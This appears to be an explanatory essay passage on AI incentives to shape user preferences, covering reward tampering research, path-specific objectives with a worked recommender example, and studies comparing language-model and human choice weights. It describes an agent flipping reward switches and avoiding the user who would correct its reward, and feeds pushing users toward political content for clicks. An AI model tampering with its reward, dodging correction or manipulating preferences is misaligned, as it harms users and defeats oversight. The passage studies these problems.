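One response is to design the system so that it has no incentive to influence people's preferences. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to work out what an AI system might have an incentive to control. A causal influence diagram has a node for each decision the system makes, a node for each part of its objective, and nodes for everything else that matters, with arrows showing what affects what. The system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its objective.

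In a feed that maximises clicks, today's video can affect clicks directly, by attracting one today, or indirectly, by changing the user's tastes and so affecting tomorrow's clicks. The proposal is for the feed to maximise clicks only through the direct effect.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked this out for systems that can alter their own reward function in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a program moving around a grid is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the program visits a user, who corrects the function. The program can also reach switches that change what it gets rewarded for. An ordinary program sets the switches so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

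One of their solutions is to have the program score its plans with its current reward function, which removes any reason to use the switches. But if the program takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Another solution is to score plans with the reward function the user would have settled on if some fixed, harmless program had been acting instead.

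The guarantees assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through what the program does. This is plausible when the reward function is a piece of code, but not when it is a person's preferences, because those also affect what the person does. Someone who becomes a conspiracy theorist, for example, may vote differently and tell friends different things.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, drop that assumption. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. If $Z_a$ is the delicate part after action $a$, an ordinary system maximises $U(a, Z_a)$. Theirs maximises

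$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. The system gets credit for what its action achieves, but only as if people's preferences had developed the way they would have under the default.

Suppose a feed shows a user one video today and one tomorrow. The user has a 60% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 50% chance of clicking on an angry political one. Seeing a political video today would raise the chance of a click on another one tomorrow to 90%, while seeing a gardening video would leave both chances unchanged. By default, the user's tastes stay the same.

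| Today's video | Expected clicks over two days, ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Political | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The ordinary feed shows the political video in order to change the user. The path-specific feed shows gardening.

### The effect without the incentive

Now suppose the user starts with a slight preference for politics, with a 60% chance of clicking on a political video and 50% for gardening. The path-specific feed shows politics today only because the user is more likely to click on it. The user's chance of clicking on politics still rises to 90%, and tomorrow the feed will choose videos based on this new taste.

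Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation of the news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences still drifted, but less than with the ordinary objective, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they show people the same topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving the systems between copies of the environment, slowed the drift at first but eventually made it worse.

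So cutting the path protects people only if the system does little harm when it isn't optimised to change them. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say that it seems hard to prove. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A system that recommends this content would radicalise the user even if it weren't optimised to do so.

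### The baseline is a counterfactual

The method also requires someone to say how preferences would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines in their simulation: freezing preferences at their starting point, assuming that each user's preference for their favourite topic gradually strengthens, and working out how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts, the last by slightly more.

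The path-specific objective depends on how a person would respond to tomorrow's video if they had today's real history but the tastes that a different feed would have given them. A researcher can run this alternative in a simulation, but no real person ever has that combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions.

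This is close to the difficulty Lucas raised. The baseline is a claim about how people would have turned out under a different regime, but the data come from the one they live in. A company could switch off recommendations for randomly chosen users and see how their tastes develop, which would be much better than guessing. But those users would still have friends who use the feed, and years of recommendations would already have shaped their own tastes.

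The choice of baseline is also partly a moral one. A chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no feed would each lead to different preferences, and it isn't obvious that any of those preferences have more authority than the ones the user has now.

### When people want to change

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system's whole purpose can be to change people, as in tutoring or therapy. If a developer treats a pupil's interest in mathematics as delicate, a tutor with a path-specific objective gets no credit for lessons that make the pupil care about the subject. The developer can leave that interest unprotected and reward its growth, but must then decide which changes are good, a judgement the method was meant to avoid.

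Few people would oppose some changes to human attitudes. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, in an experiment with 400 people, whether reflective conversations with an AI could make people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The conversations raised intellectual humility by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. A path-specific objective that protected people's attitudes would give a system no reason to cause this change.

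*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes an outside standard for telling good influence from bad. It compares how people's views change after talking to a language model with how they changed in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens discuss proposals after receiving balanced information. This is more attractive than treating all influence as suspect, because people should sometimes change their minds. But a model could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll with bad arguments, and no such poll exists for most of what people discuss with a chatbot.

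The fairest test may be the last one in Carroll and colleagues' table, which allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. It permits teaching a pupil who wants to learn and is glad afterwards, but it rules out teaching the reluctant piano student, whose earlier self objects. It would rule out many other worthwhile changes for the same reason.

### Estimating the weights behind choices

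A more modest use of economists' structural parameters is to check whether an AI system weighs things as people do. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Lucas critique to argue that matching people's choices is not enough, because an AI system can make the same choices for different reasons and then diverge from people when circumstances change. Its method fits the same decision model to people's choices and to a language model's, then compares the estimated weights.

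They apply it to how 4,307 Americans divided the 1,440 minutes of a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. The person chooses the minutes $h_j$ for each activity to maximise

$$\sum_j w_j \ln h_j$$

where the weight $w_j$ depends on characteristics such as age, income and marital status. The best choice gives each activity a share of the day equal to its share of the weights. With weights of 2 for work, 2 for leisure, 5 for sleep and 3 for the rest, for example, sleep gets 5/12 of the day, or 600 minutes.

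Qi and colleagues then asked five language models to plan a day for people with the same characteristics. They measured how closely the effects of those characteristics in the models matched the effects in people, where 1 means the same pattern and a negative score means the effects tended to go the opposite way. Claude 3.7 came closest to people, scoring 0.78 for work, while Qwen 2.5 had negative scores for all three activities they compared. Some of the largest gaps were for Black and married people.

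These results call for caution because the prompt printed in the paper omits the person's marital status, which could explain the gap for married people. The published formulas also aren't quite consistent with each other. The researchers set the weight on "everything else" to zero as a reference point. With that weight, the formula for shares implies that nobody spends any time on "everything else", but people average 349 minutes.

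To test whether the weights are stable, Qi and colleagues changed the mix of people in the data and re-estimated them. When they altered the racial mix, the weights changed by about 15%, compared with 75% for the coefficients of an ordinary regression. This stability is useful, but the test only changes who is in the data while each person's behaviour stays the same, so it doesn't address the Lucas critique. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters may drift when preferences or institutions change.

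If people's weights shift as they use AI systems, a language model could also come to match those weights without changing. Repeating the estimates every few years, separately for heavy users and for people who rarely use AI, would help reveal such a shift. Since people choose how much to use these systems, showing that the systems caused the shift would require some random variation in access.
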